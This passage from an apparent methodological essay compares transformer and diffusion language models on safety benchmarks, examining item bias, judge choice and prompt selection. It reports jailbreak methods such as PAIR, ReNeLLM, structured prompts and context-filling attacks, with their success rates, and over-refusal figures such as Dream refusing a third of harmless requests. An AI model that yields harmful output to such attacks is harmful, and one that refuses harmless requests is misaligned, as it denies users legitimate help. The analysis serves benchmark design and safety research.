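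Despite the poor fit, the same five traits appeared when Contreras analyzed the two halves of the runs separately. The similarity of the loadings was at least 0.957 for every trait, where 1 means identical. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so this shows that those models answer consistently but not that other models would have the same traits. In a harder check, Contreras left out one developer at a time. Most items stayed with their original trait, but without OpenAI's four models the similarity for verbosity fell to 0.611. Adding several diffusion models to the pool might change other traits too.

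The models' questionnaire answers also failed to predict their behavior. Contreras collected the models' responses to 20 everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09 across the five traits. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40. Guardedness, the trait closest to safety, had a correlation of −0.14, even though its human ratings were the most reliable of the five. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. With only 25 models, these correlations are imprecise, but a safety team would be unwise to compare architectures by asking models how cautious they are.

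This last failure concerns questionnaires, and a benchmark that scores responses to real requests doesn't depend on self-description. The poor fit is more relevant to benchmarks, because a simple DIF analysis assumes that each item measures one trait, and the items written specifically for AI did not all do so.

### What separate tests cost

If people take one test and models take another, no one can tell whether a person who scores 80% did better than a model that scores 80%. The same would be true of separate safety tests for transformers and diffusion models. Each test might accurately rank models of its own architecture, but the scores wouldn't help a buyer choose between the two architectures.

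Psychologists sometimes use different tests for the same ability, for example with children and adults. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that this makes it easy to question whether both tests measure that ability. To link two tests, an analyst needs either items that appear in both or test-takers who take both. With shared items, the analyst again faces the problem of choosing anchors. Using a system that can take both tests also requires assumptions. For example, DiffusionGemma could take a transformer test while writing from left to right and a diffusion test while denoising, but the analyst would have to assume that it is equally safe in both modes.

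One reply is that a benchmark needs only to rank systems, not to measure a trait. Sühr and colleagues discuss this view, citing the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. When researchers recreated the test set of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labeled pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking, but add that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data. People and language models don't share training data, and neither do most pairs of models with different architectures.

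### Items on which students and chatbots diverge

Another option is to keep a shared test and look for items that work differently for humans and machines. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 22-item high school chemistry test taken by 931 students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam with over 4,800 respondents. The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each chatbot took each test 20 times, which gave 120 sets of answers for each test.

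The researchers matched students and chatbots on their scores on the other items, then ran the Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression. Logistic regression flagged ten chemistry items and ten entrance exam items, counting only differences that were statistically significant and large enough to matter. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 entrance exam items.

The Mantel-Haenszel list included all 20 items that logistic regression flagged, but labeled each as favoring the opposite group. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat this as a disagreement between the methods. A reversed label seems more likely, because methods that disagreed for ordinary reasons would sometimes agree by chance. For example, the Mantel-Haenszel list labels chemistry item 6 as favoring chatbots, but 91.8% of students and 47.9% of chatbot runs answered it correctly, even though the chatbots did slightly better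 on the test as a whole. The logistic regression labels fit the raw results much better.

To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with a random group of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression never flagged an entrance exam item. On the chemistry test, it flagged three items in more than 10% of the runs. Scores on those three had almost no correlation with scores on the rest of the test (0.11 or less), so the researchers recommend using the method only on items with a correlation of at least 0.20. This rule removes one of the ten flagged chemistry items.

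Two chemistry experts then looked for explanations. The table shows the eight items they discussed:

| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | What the experts thought mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Avoiding the common mistake that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Keeping track of a solution's concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Applying conservation of matter to the whole system |
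| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Following the rules for oxidation states |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Reading diagrams that leave out the solvent |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Matching symbols to pictures of solutions |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Seeing that a stated volume applies only to gases, then a long calculation |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Seeing what "under the same conditions" implies about gas volumes |

The diagram explanation is plausible and fits Firestone's distinction. The chatbots received each test as a PDF, so they may have failed items 6 and 7 because they misread the pictures, not because they didn't know the chemistry. Giving them an accurate description of each picture would help show which was the cause.

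The other explanations are less convincing. The experts blamed long procedures for the chatbots' trouble with item 14, but item 16 also has several steps and the chatbots did very well on it. The experts knew which group each item favored before they read it, and they did not examine unflagged items for comparison. When Zheng and Yang's labelers described capability items without knowing which had high DIF, no feature explained the difference.

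A more serious limitation is that the 120 sets of answers came from six chatbots, so they are repeated samples rather than independent test-takers. The check with random students can't detect this problem, because every student in those groups was a different person. A better check would pick six students and enter each one 20 times, with small random changes to their answers. If logistic regression then also flagged about ten items, the original flags might reflect the quirks of six test-takers rather than a difference between people and chatbots. The same check would work for a safety benchmark with many runs from a few diffusion models, using randomly chosen transformers in place of the students.

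## Experiments that run the same safety tests on different architectures

The most direct way to compare architectures is to give them the same test, as the chemistry study did with students and chatbots. Several teams have run standard safety benchmarks on diffusion models, and some have compared the results with those of left-to-right models. They mostly report the share of unsafe responses, so a lower figure is better.

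### Diffusion models on tests built for other designs

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three open diffusion models: LLaDA, its successor LLaDA-1.5, and Dream. The team used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and the 400 in HarmBench. GPT-4o judged the JailbreakBench responses, and a Llama model trained for the purpose judged the HarmBench responses. Besides the plain requests, the team tested three automated methods of making prompts more persuasive, all developed against left-to-right models. It also tested its own class of structured prompts.

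| Unsafe responses | LLaDA, JailbreakBench | Dream, JailbreakBench | LLaDA, HarmBench | Dream, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 15% | 0% | 22% | 1% |
| PAIR (inherited method) | 18% | 8% | 33% | 2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (inherited) | 12% | 5% | 8% | 1% |
| ReNeLLM (inherited) | 63% | 11% | 44% | 6% |
| Structured prompts | 86% | 33% | 78% | 14% |

LLaDA-1.5 scored within a few points of LLaDA throughout. On HarmBench, all three diffusion models had lower unsafe rates than GPT-4o under each of the inherited methods. Under another inherited method, which requires access to the model's weights, LLaDA-1.5 responded unsafely to 16% of JailbreakBench requests, compared with about 50% for the left-to-right model Llama-3-8B. He and colleagues call this advantage a "safety blessing" and attribute it to denoising, because later passes often replaced unsafe wording from early passes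 with a refusal.

The comparison with Llama is weaker than it looks. The 50% comes from another team's paper, and He and colleagues made LLaDA-1.5 fill in its response from left to right for this test, to be fair to a method designed for that order. The model's ability to write in any order therefore can't explain the gap.

Their theory of the blessing starts from D, the probability that a response is unsafe at a given pass. If each pass multiplies D by a factor α below 1, the final D is at most the starting value times the product of all the factors. With α = 0.9, 32 passes would reduce D to about 3% of its starting value. He and colleagues found that the product was well below 1 for most inherited methods and close to 1 for structured prompts, and concluded that structured prompts get around the reduction. But they estimated each α as the ratio of D on consecutive passes, so the product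 is just the last D divided by the first. A product near 1 only means that the responses ended up about as unsafe as they began. The estimate of D is also crude, since it counts a response as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "Hello!".

It is also unclear whether structured prompts are a weakness of diffusion models in particular. He and colleagues report no attack success rate for a left-to-right model on their own structured prompts. The ReNeLLM attack includes a structured element, and removing it cut the attack's success rate on LLaDA from 63% to 9%. But ReNeLLM worked better on GPT-4o, a left-to-right model, than on the diffusion models, so both designs may be vulnerable to structured prompts.

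### Changing how one model generates text

LLaDA and GPT-4o differ in size, training data and developer as well as architecture. *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, by Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, tries to separate the effect of the sampling method (the procedure that turns a model's predictions into text) from the effect of what the model has learned. It concludes that the sampling method is a distinct factor with a central role in safety. It also describes failures in which a model's internal state recovers only partly from a harmful direction, which a judge reading the text could not see.

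Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrustLDM*, tested LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, Dream and a mixture-of-experts version of LLaDA on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, on JailbreakBench, and on 500 privacy items in which the model manages a database and should withhold personal information. GPT-4o judged the responses to harmful requests.

Diffusion models can fill a gap in existing text, so the benchmark includes tests that supply text around the space for the response. Without such text, each of the four models responded unsafely to at most 3% of harmful requests. With text on both sides, the rates ranged from 58% to 93%. Even a warning about the consequences of the harmful act, placed after the gap, raised LLaDA's rate of unsafe responses on the AdvBench items from 3% to 36%.

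Mo and colleagues also varied the order in which the models filled in their responses. The table compares left-to-right order with the more usual method of first filling in the positions where the model is most confident. Both columns use the same weights and items, and the rates are averages over the four models. The last column gives the difference in the log odds of a safe response, which is positive where the confident-first order was safer.

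| Test | Supplied text (short version) | Unsafe, left to right | Unsafe, confident first | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | None | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| | After the response | 40% | 37% | 0.13 |
| | On both sides | 90% | 75% | 1.10 |
| Privacy | None | 51.2% | 42.0% | 0.37 |
| | After the response | 68.5% | 67.7% | 0.04 |
| | On both sides | 96.7% | 99.0% | −1.22 |

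A gap of 1.10 is an odds ratio of 3, the same as for the invented phishing item. The confident-first order was much safer on harmful requests with text on both sides, but less safe on the matching privacy items. So the effect of generation order can depend on the test even when the weights don't change.

The result for harmful requests is fragile. The gap shrinks to 0.55 on JailbreakBench. When the supplied text is longer, it disappears on JailbreakBench and slightly reverses on AdvBench. The privacy result is steadier, at −0.67 with longer text. Three of the four models also belong to the LLaDA family. A diffusion model that writes from left to right can still use text that comes after the blank it is filling, so this experiment tests only the effect of writing order, not every difference between a diffusion model and an ordinary transformer.

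A model can also have a low unsafe rate because it writes poorly. Mo and colleagues attribute the low rates they saw with random order to worse text, and some of the low rates for very long responses to repetition and meaningless tokens.

### How far the gap moves between tests

Percentage points are a poor scale for judging whether a gap has changed. On HarmBench, LLaDA's unsafe rate is 21 points above Dream's for plain requests and 64 points above it for structured prompts. In log odds, the gap hardly changes, from 3.3 for plain requests to 3.1 for structured prompts. Dream's rate on plain requests was close to zero, where the same difference in log odds produces a smaller gap in points.

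For diffusion against left-to-right models, the published rates supply only half of the calculation. On JailbreakBench with the inherited method, LLaDA-1.5 was unsafe 16% of the time and Llama-3-8B about 50%, a gap of 1.66 in log odds in favor of the diffusion model. On structured prompts, LLaDA-1.5 was unsafe 87% of the time. How far the gap moved depends on the rate for Llama-3-8B, which He and colleagues don't report:

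| If Llama-3-8B's unsafe rate on structured prompts were | Gap in favor of the diffusion model | Change from the inherited method |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | About 1.6 | Almost none |
| 87% | 0 | −1.66 |
| 50% | −1.90 | −3.56 |

The diffusion model would keep its full advantage only if the left-to-right model failed almost every time. That is plausible, given how well ReNeLLM worked on GPT-4o, but someone would have to test it.

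A large change would resemble DIF, with the structured prompts as the suspected items and the inherited prompts as the anchors. Using the structured prompts as the anchors instead would fit the responses equally well, and the inherited prompts would then appear to favor diffusion models. He and colleagues tacitly make the first choice when they describe diffusion models as basically safe with one failure mode.

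Shifts of this size also occur between models of the same architecture. LLaDA and Dream are both diffusion models, but the gap between them on JailbreakBench is 0.9 under PAIR and 2.5 with structured prompts. Something other than architecture must explain this change of 1.6. As with the capability leaderboards, one model of each architecture is too few to isolate the effect of architecture.

Safety training is one likely source of such differences, and its effects can be large. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran StrongREJECT's harmful requests on LLaDA and Dream before and after instruction training, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. LLaDA's unsafe rate fell from 86.26% to 1.29% and Dream's from 66.45% to 1.92%. These drops are 6.2 and 4.6 in log odds within one architecture, several times the gap between LLaDA-1.5 and Llama-3-8B. If one developer trained on structured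 prompts and another didn't, the gap between their models would change just as it would if architecture were responsible.

Test settings can matter as much. LLaDA responded unsafely to 15% of plain JailbreakBench requests in tests by He and colleagues, but to only 1% of the same requests in tests by Mo and colleagues, a gap of 2.9 in log odds. Both studies used GPT-4o as the judge. One possible reason for the gap is that the model filled in an average of four tokens per pass in the first study and only one in the second, but response lengths and other settings differed too. Someone who compares a diffusion rate from one paper with a transformer rate from another could easily find a large effect of architecture where none exists.

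None of the three studies of diffusion models reports a DIF test. Rates for whole benchmarks can show that a pattern is worth testing for DIF, but they can't replace the test because they leave out the item-level responses that matching requires.

### Models with and without built-in reasoning

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study, compared 32 open models from 13 families, with between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters. Some of the models reasoned before answering. The roughly 22,000 prompts came from AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, classified each response nine times, and the study used the majority verdict.

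The three safest models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which can reason at length. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning and training matter more for safety than size or architecture. They use "architecture" to mean features such as a mixture of experts or hybrid attention. They tested no diffusion models, so their conclusion doesn't extend to denoising.

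Two of the scoring rules work against reasoning models:

- A response counts as safe only if both the reasoning and the answer are safe. If each part had an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, a reasoning model would fail 19% of the time and a model that only answers 10%.
- Each model's score on a dataset is its worst result across several adversarial settings. Models with a reasoning switch went through these settings in both modes, which gave them at least eight chances to do badly, compared with five for other models. Suppose the unsafe rates in different settings average 20% and vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The worst of five would then average about 32%, and the worst of eight about 34%.

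These rules make the reasoning models' lead more impressive, but they don't show that reasoning caused it. The top three models come from two developers, OpenAI and Alibaba, which may have invested more in safety. GPT-OSS-20B also did well in its fast mode, which suggests that long reasoning during the test isn't the whole explanation. In a clear counterexample, DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and the resulting models were consistently less safe than the originals.

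Pure state-space models, which none of these studies covers, have failure modes of their own.

### What each comparison isolates

The studies differ in how much they hold constant. The table runs from the weakest control to the strongest.

| Comparison | Held constant | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models, such as LLaDA and GPT-4o | Prompts and judge | Architecture, size, training data, safety training |
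| A model and its converted version, such as Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma | Also most of the training | Architecture, the extra training for the conversion |
| One model with reasoning on or off | Also the weights | Reasoning, and the length and format of the response |
| One model with two ways of generating text, such as DiffusionGemma | The weights | The generation method, and how well the weights suit it |

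Safety can vary widely between successive versions of one model line, so comparing unrelated models gives only weak evidence about the effect of architecture. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports unsafe rates of about 19% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4 under automated adversarial testing. A diffusion model could look safer or less safe than Gemma depending on which generation the tester picked.

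Converted models are a better control, but it can be hard to tell what a model inherited. *DiffuGuard* (2025) found that Dream was the safest of several diffusion model families. LLaDA was about as safe as common open left-to-right models, and MMaDA was the least safe. Dream began as Qwen2.5-7B, and *DiffuGuard* suggests that it may have inherited that model's safety. But Wang and colleagues reported a figure of 66.45% for Dream before instruction training, which implies that most of its caution came later.

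Dream may also just refuse more requests in general. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that Dream refused 33% of the harmless requests in XSTest, the highest rate among three diffusion models. A comparison of Dream with Qwen2.5 therefore needs to include harmless requests too.

DiffusionGemma is a cleaner case because Google DeepMind converted it from the released, safety-trained version of Gemma 4, using less than 10% of the original number of training tokens. A researcher could separate the effect of the retraining from that of denoising by running one safety benchmark on Gemma 4 and on DiffusionGemma in both modes, as in the earlier GPQA example.

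Google DeepMind's capability results suggest that the effect of the method would vary from test to test. These scores are for the same weights with reasoning on:

| Test | Left to right | Denoising | Advantage of left to right, in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 84.2 | 69.1 | 0.87 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (difficult reasoning) | 59.1 | 47.6 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 78.8 | 77.6 | 0.07 |
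| IFEval (following instructions) | 97.2 | 97.4 | −0.08 |

Differences in training between developers can't explain this variation. None of the safety studies provides equally good evidence that changing how a model generates text can help on some tests and hurt on others. If a safety benchmark mixes items that require long chains of reasoning with items that only require following an instruction, denoising might affect the two kinds differently too, but this is an open question.

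No one appears to have published safety benchmark results for DiffusionGemma in both modes. The model card for Google's *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it* reports "minimal policy violations" and few unjustified refusals but gives no rates. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the parent model in nearly the same words. Two models could both fit this description and still differ by several points on HarmBench.

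The experiment would need enough prompts to detect a moderate difference. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on three capability tests and found similar accuracy, but with only about 30 prompts per test it could not rule out moderate differences. Suppose that on 15% of prompts one mode of DiffusionGemma responded safely and the other did not, and that one mode's overall rate of safe responses was 5 percentage points higher. A researcher would need about 470 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the result would still cover only one model.

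Switching reasoning on or off also keeps the weights constant, but it only measures what reasoning does for a model already trained to reason, not the effects of denoising or of the training itself. The switch can also have side effects. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, DiffusionGemma scored 54.3 with reasoning and 66.0 without. Google DeepMind says that the model sometimes failed to mark the end of its reasoning, which can lower the score even when the reasoning is correct. A similar fault on a safety benchmark could lead a judge to treat private reasoning as part of the answer.

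### Is it fair to test one architecture's weak spot?

In a hypothetical benchmark of 300 ordinary harmful requests, a transformer and a diffusion model both respond safely 90% of the time. If someone adds 100 items that use the editable context of diffusion models, and the diffusion model passes 20 of them, its score drops to 72.5%. The transformer can't take the new items in the same form, so its score stays at 90%.

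This is an unfair comparison of how inclined the two models are to avoid harm. The diffusion model looks worse because the benchmark's designer looked for its weaknesses and not for the transformer's. Left-to-right models have weaknesses too. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training can teach such a model to change only the first few words of a response and rely on consistency for the rest. In Li and colleagues' study, a class of test that exploits the start of the response raised unsafe rates by 34.6 to 41.4 percentage points. A designer who added 100 items of that kind instead could reverse the ranking.

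The added items may be an entirely fair measure of risk, since people who want harmful output will use whatever works, including prompts that don't suit both architectures. He and colleagues tried structured prompts by hand on Gemini Diffusion, a Google model whose weights aren't public, and got unsafe responses to 5 of 10 requests. With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, but it is clearly not negligible. Leaving such prompts out because transformers might handle them better would hide a real danger from a buyer. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* takes a similar position on transparency, arguing that developers should audit new architectures that do more of their computation in a form people can't read.

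Whether the *TrustLDM* tests reflect a real risk depends partly on how people will use the model. A company that runs a diffusion model on its own servers can limit users to a chat window, so they can't supply text around the response. Tests that depend on such text would then overstate the risk. If the weights are open, anyone can use the model's full editing ability, so the same tests describe a real threat. Structured prompts need only a chat window, so they matter in both cases.

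Some evidence suggests that tests aimed at diffusion models measure more than a weakness specific to their design. Yamabe and Sakuma (2026), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, trained diffusion models to resist one such weakness, and the models also became more robust on conventional adversarial tests. This would happen if both kinds of test measure the same underlying trait, but it could also happen if the training just made the models refuse more.

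It is also too early to say what a diffusion-specific test should target. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026) found that the middle of LLaDA's response matters more for safety than the beginning. Wang and colleagues found the strongest effects near the beginning, and a separate effect from what the model settles on in its earliest passes. The two teams used different wording at different positions, which may explain the disagreement. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a position by training models to stop wherever harmful content appears. A benchmark based on one of these accounts could miss weaknesses that a benchmark based on another would find.

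The most useful report for a buyer would give two results. The first would cover the items that every architecture can take in the same form, and only this result would suit a DIF analysis. The second would give each architecture's worst results on tests designed for it and limited to the ways the buyer plans to use the model. The second result is comparable across architectures only if testers search equally hard for weaknesses in each design, but they have had much more practice with left-to-right models.

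## How the selection of items can favor one architecture

The people who build a benchmark can favor one architecture just by choosing which prompts to include. For example, a transformer could score better or worse than a diffusion model depending on whether the prompts ask for help with cybercrime or about dangerous uses of medicines.

| | Safe on type A | Safe on type B | Score with 60% type A | Score with 80% type A |
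|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 90% | 50% | 74% | 82% |
| System 2 | 70% | 90% | 78% | 74% |

The ranking reverses at the point where type A items make up two thirds of the test and both systems score about 77%. Neither version of the test contains a mistake. A hospital has good reason to give type B items more weight, while a software company has good reason to favor type A. Statistics can show how the ranking depends on the mix, but someone has to decide which risks the score should represent.

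*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a real example. AIR-Bench 2024 takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. For four of these categories, Yu and colleagues multiplied each model's failure rate by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. The averages in the last two columns follow from their figures.

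| | Self-harm | Hate | Sexual content | Violence | Equal weights | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of WildChat | 0.05% | 0.14% | 5.93% | 0.79% | | |
| Claude 3 Opus refuses | 97.8% | 91.0% | 68.8% | 82.8% | 85.1% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 8B refuses | 90.0% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 79.3% | 82.9% | 80.2% |

Claude 3 Opus refuses more often in three of the four categories, but it trails in the weighted average because requests for sexual content are so common. Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves model rankings, but this holds only within a category, not for this total. Weighting by frequency also ignores severity. Claude 3 Opus would lead again if each failure in the other three categories counted more than about 15 times as much as one on sexual content. Both models generate text from left to right, so architecture doesn't explain the reversal, but the same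 reversal could occur between a transformer and a diffusion model.

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 186 (89%) use fixed data, 170 (81%) test only known risks, and 72 (34%) document their blind spots. The team stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer revealed new patterns, so these percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks in general. If the original selection of items favored one architecture, fixed data keeps that bias when a new architecture is tested. Yu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark builders covers whether prompts came from user logs, researchers, language models or crowd workers, but not which models helped filter them, which can matter just as much.

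### Keeping the items that a model fails

A test that every model passes is not much use, so test builders often discard easy items. *FLEX* (2025), a test of social bias, excludes any scenario that GPT-3.5 answered fairly in at least three of five runs.

This kind of filter lowers the scores of the model used for filtering and of any model that makes similar mistakes. Suppose two transformers and a diffusion model each fail 200 of 1,000 prompts, and the test builders keep only the 200 that the first transformer failed. If the second transformer failed 120 of those and the diffusion model failed 60, they score 40% and 70% on the new test, even though both scored 80% on the original.

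Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect on tests of language understanding. They used 18 pretrained models in turn as the "adversary", the model whose successes decide which items to remove. For each adversary and each of four datasets, they ran a filtering program called AFLite:

1. Train many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using the adversary's internal representation of the text.
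2. Remove every test item that more than a set share of the classifiers get right.
3. Repeat until a round removes few items.

They then trained all 18 models separately on the full training data and tested them on the items that remained. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, when guessing would give about 33%. Rankings depended heavily on the choice of adversary. Some of this is noise, because the scores were so close that a few items could change a model's rank. But nearly every model fell several places when the adversary came from the same pretrained model, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

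This is good evidence that filtering penalizes models closely related to the adversary. It is weaker evidence about architectures, because all 18 models were transformers, and most were designed to read text rather than write it.

Phang and colleagues also found that stronger adversaries left more items on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer. A safety benchmark filtered this way could rank models mostly on prompts where reasonable people disagree about whether a refusal is right.

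### How OR-Bench-Hard selected its prompts

OR-Bench-Hard, one of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed, is a current example of selection by several models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, built it as follows:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each as five requests that sound harmful but should be safe to answer.
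2. GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70b and Gemini-1.5-pro voted on whether each new request really was safe. About 80,000 prompts made it into the full set.
3. A panel of large models responded to the prompts. The panel included GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, Llama-2-70b, Llama-3-70b, Claude-3-opus, Qwen-1.5-72B and Gemini-1.5-pro.
4. The team took the prompts that at least three panel members refused, and drew about 1,000 of them at random.

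A refusal counts as a failure on this test, so lower figures are better:

| Model | Named as a panel member | Refused in the full set | Refused in OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | Yes | 5.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini-1.0-pro | No | 5.2% | 9.7% |

GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 refused almost four times as often as Claude-3-opus on the full set, but much less often on the hard subset. The team scored the full set by looking for phrases and the subset with GPT-4, but this difference doesn't explain the reversal. When they applied both methods to a sample, the results differed by less than a point for each of these two models.

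This is probably partly because Claude-3-opus's own refusals helped decide which prompts were included. That can't be the whole reason, because Claude-3-haiku's refusal rate rose from 20.9% on the full set to 96.2% on the subset, and Cui and colleagues don't name it as a panel member. Claude-3-haiku may refuse the same prompts as Claude-3-opus, while many of GPT-3.5-turbo-0301's refusals may be on prompts that other models answer. Cui and colleagues suspect the selection method in a similar case, where Llama-2-70b refused slightly less often than the smaller Llama-2 models on the full set but more often on the subset. Cui and colleagues warn that the subset exaggerates refusal rates and that the full set is closer to normal use.

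The results for Gemini-1.0-pro show a different effect, which may matter more for new architectures. It refused 53.6% of the prompts about sexual content in the full set, but only 15.1% of those in the hard subset. The panel members with published rates refused at most 10% of such prompts in the full set, so most of the ones Gemini-1.0-pro refused probably didn't get the three panel refusals needed for inclusion in the hard subset. If diffusion models wrongly refused some kind of harmless prompt that transformers answer, such as a form with blanks, a subset chosen by this panel would contain hardly any of those prompts and would understate how often diffusion models wrongly refuse.

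The vote in the second step could tilt the test the other way, in favor of the models that voted, because it removes prompts that they label harmful. Cui and colleagues tried Claude-3-opus as a voter but dropped it because it labeled too many prompts harmful. The test could therefore still include prompts that Claude-3-opus labels harmful, and refusing them would count against it. Cui and colleagues argue that the choice of voters introduces only limited bias, since research suggests that a model's ability to judge is separate from its own safety training.

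Selecting for refusals also concentrates labeling mistakes. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are actually harmful. As a made-up example, suppose at least three panel members refuse half of these harmful prompts but only 3% of the harmless ones. Harmful prompts would then make up 23% of the hard subset, and a model would lose points for correctly refusing them. Their share would rise whenever the panel refuses harmful prompts more often than harmless ones.

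Phang and colleagues suggested combining several different adversaries to avoid putting any single model at too great a disadvantage. A panel like this one spreads the disadvantage across developers but not across architectures, since all its named models generate text from left to right.

### Writing or tuning prompts on one kind of system

Builders can also use a model, called the adversary, while they write the items. For ANLI, a harder successor to MNLI, people wrote examples and learned immediately whether the adversary had got them wrong. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at about chance on the second and third rounds of ANLI, while RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in those rounds, scored well below chance. They drew no firm conclusion because they had only two adversaries to study in datasets built this way.

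Test builders often tune the wording of a harmful request until it works on some set of models. Suppose a transformer and a diffusion model each respond unsafely to 10% of plain requests, and a team writes 20 versions of each request and keeps the one that works best on transformers. If the versions' effects have a standard deviation of 0.7 in log odds, with half of the variance common to both architectures and half specific to transformers, the chosen versions would raise the unsafe rate to about 29% for the transformer and 18% for the diffusion model. The diffusion model would look much safer only because the team tuned the prompts on transformers.

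This could explain some of the "safety blessing" that He and colleagues reported for diffusion models, since they observed it with methods that others had developed against left-to-right models. A DIF test would miss the problem if the tuning shifted every item by about the same amount.

Several recent studies have checked whether a benchmark favors or penalizes the models that helped build it. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), a method for building safety benchmarks, uses a group of development models to choose prompts. The researchers rebuilt the benchmark without each of three model families and compared the resulting rankings of ten other models with the original ranking:

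| Change to the construction | Kendall's tau with the original ranking | Pairs that changed order, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out Llama | 0.867 | 3 |
| Leave out Gemma | 0.911 | 2 |
| Leave out OLMo | 0.911 | 2 |
| Keep all families but reuse no prompts | 0.822 | 4 |

Leaving out a family changed the ranking less than replacing all the prompts did, so there is no sign here that the choice of families matters. But all three families generate text from left to right, so a benchmark made without Llama is still tuned on Llama's architecture.

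Studies of tests written by language models are also mostly reassuring. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which generates tests of code security, produced 40 alternative scenarios with an entirely different set of models. Rankings on the two versions correlated at above 0.9, with no systematic bias for or against the models that built each version. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports almost no advantage for models on reasoning tests written by their own family, and none of the four families tested came first on its own test. *BenchBench* (2026) found measurable but usually modest family effects.

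These effects look smaller than the ones Phang and colleagues found, possibly because asking a model to write a test is different from keeping only the items it fails. The results make me less worried about comparisons between model families, but we can't learn much about denoising from them.

*ArenaBencher* (2025) tries to prevent bias while the test is being built. It rewrites items using feedback from a random sample of models and measures fairness by how evenly failures are spread across the whole pool. This discourages builders from singling out one model. But an even spread would be the wrong target for comparing architectures, because if diffusion models were less safe, an accurate test would show more failures for them.

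### Short tests built for the systems already measured

Builders of short tests often keep the items that are most informative about existing models. One of the methods that Spagliardi and colleagues tested adds up the information each item provides about every model in the calibration group, then keeps the items with the highest totals. With 70 transformers and two diffusion models in the group, the selection would depend almost entirely on the transformers.

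The same procedure first drops items on which the models hardly differ. If every model in the group declines to complete a phishing template, that item does not help distinguish them, so the procedure removes it from the short test. If a diffusion model tested later does complete such templates, the short test would miss a failure that the full benchmark would have caught. The short test could still reproduce the original models' ranking almost perfectly.

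It may help to choose items that represent the whole benchmark. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues compared two ways of choosing items on capability tests, using results from about 400 models. Grouping similar items and taking the most typical one from each group predicted full scores much more accurately than taking the items with the highest discrimination. Representative selection still depends on the calibration models, because their responses determine which items count as similar. On one set of benchmarks, Habba and colleagues needed about 100 models for reliable results.

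Random selection doesn't depend on the calibration models, and it loses little accuracy if the test isn't too short. On the same set of benchmarks, rankings from 25 random items per dataset correlated at 0.82 with the full ranking, compared with 0.88 for Habba and colleagues' method. With 200 items, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.97. To compare architectures, I would use random selection and accept a slightly longer test to avoid favoring the architecture that dominates the calibration data.

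### Checking a benchmark for selection effects

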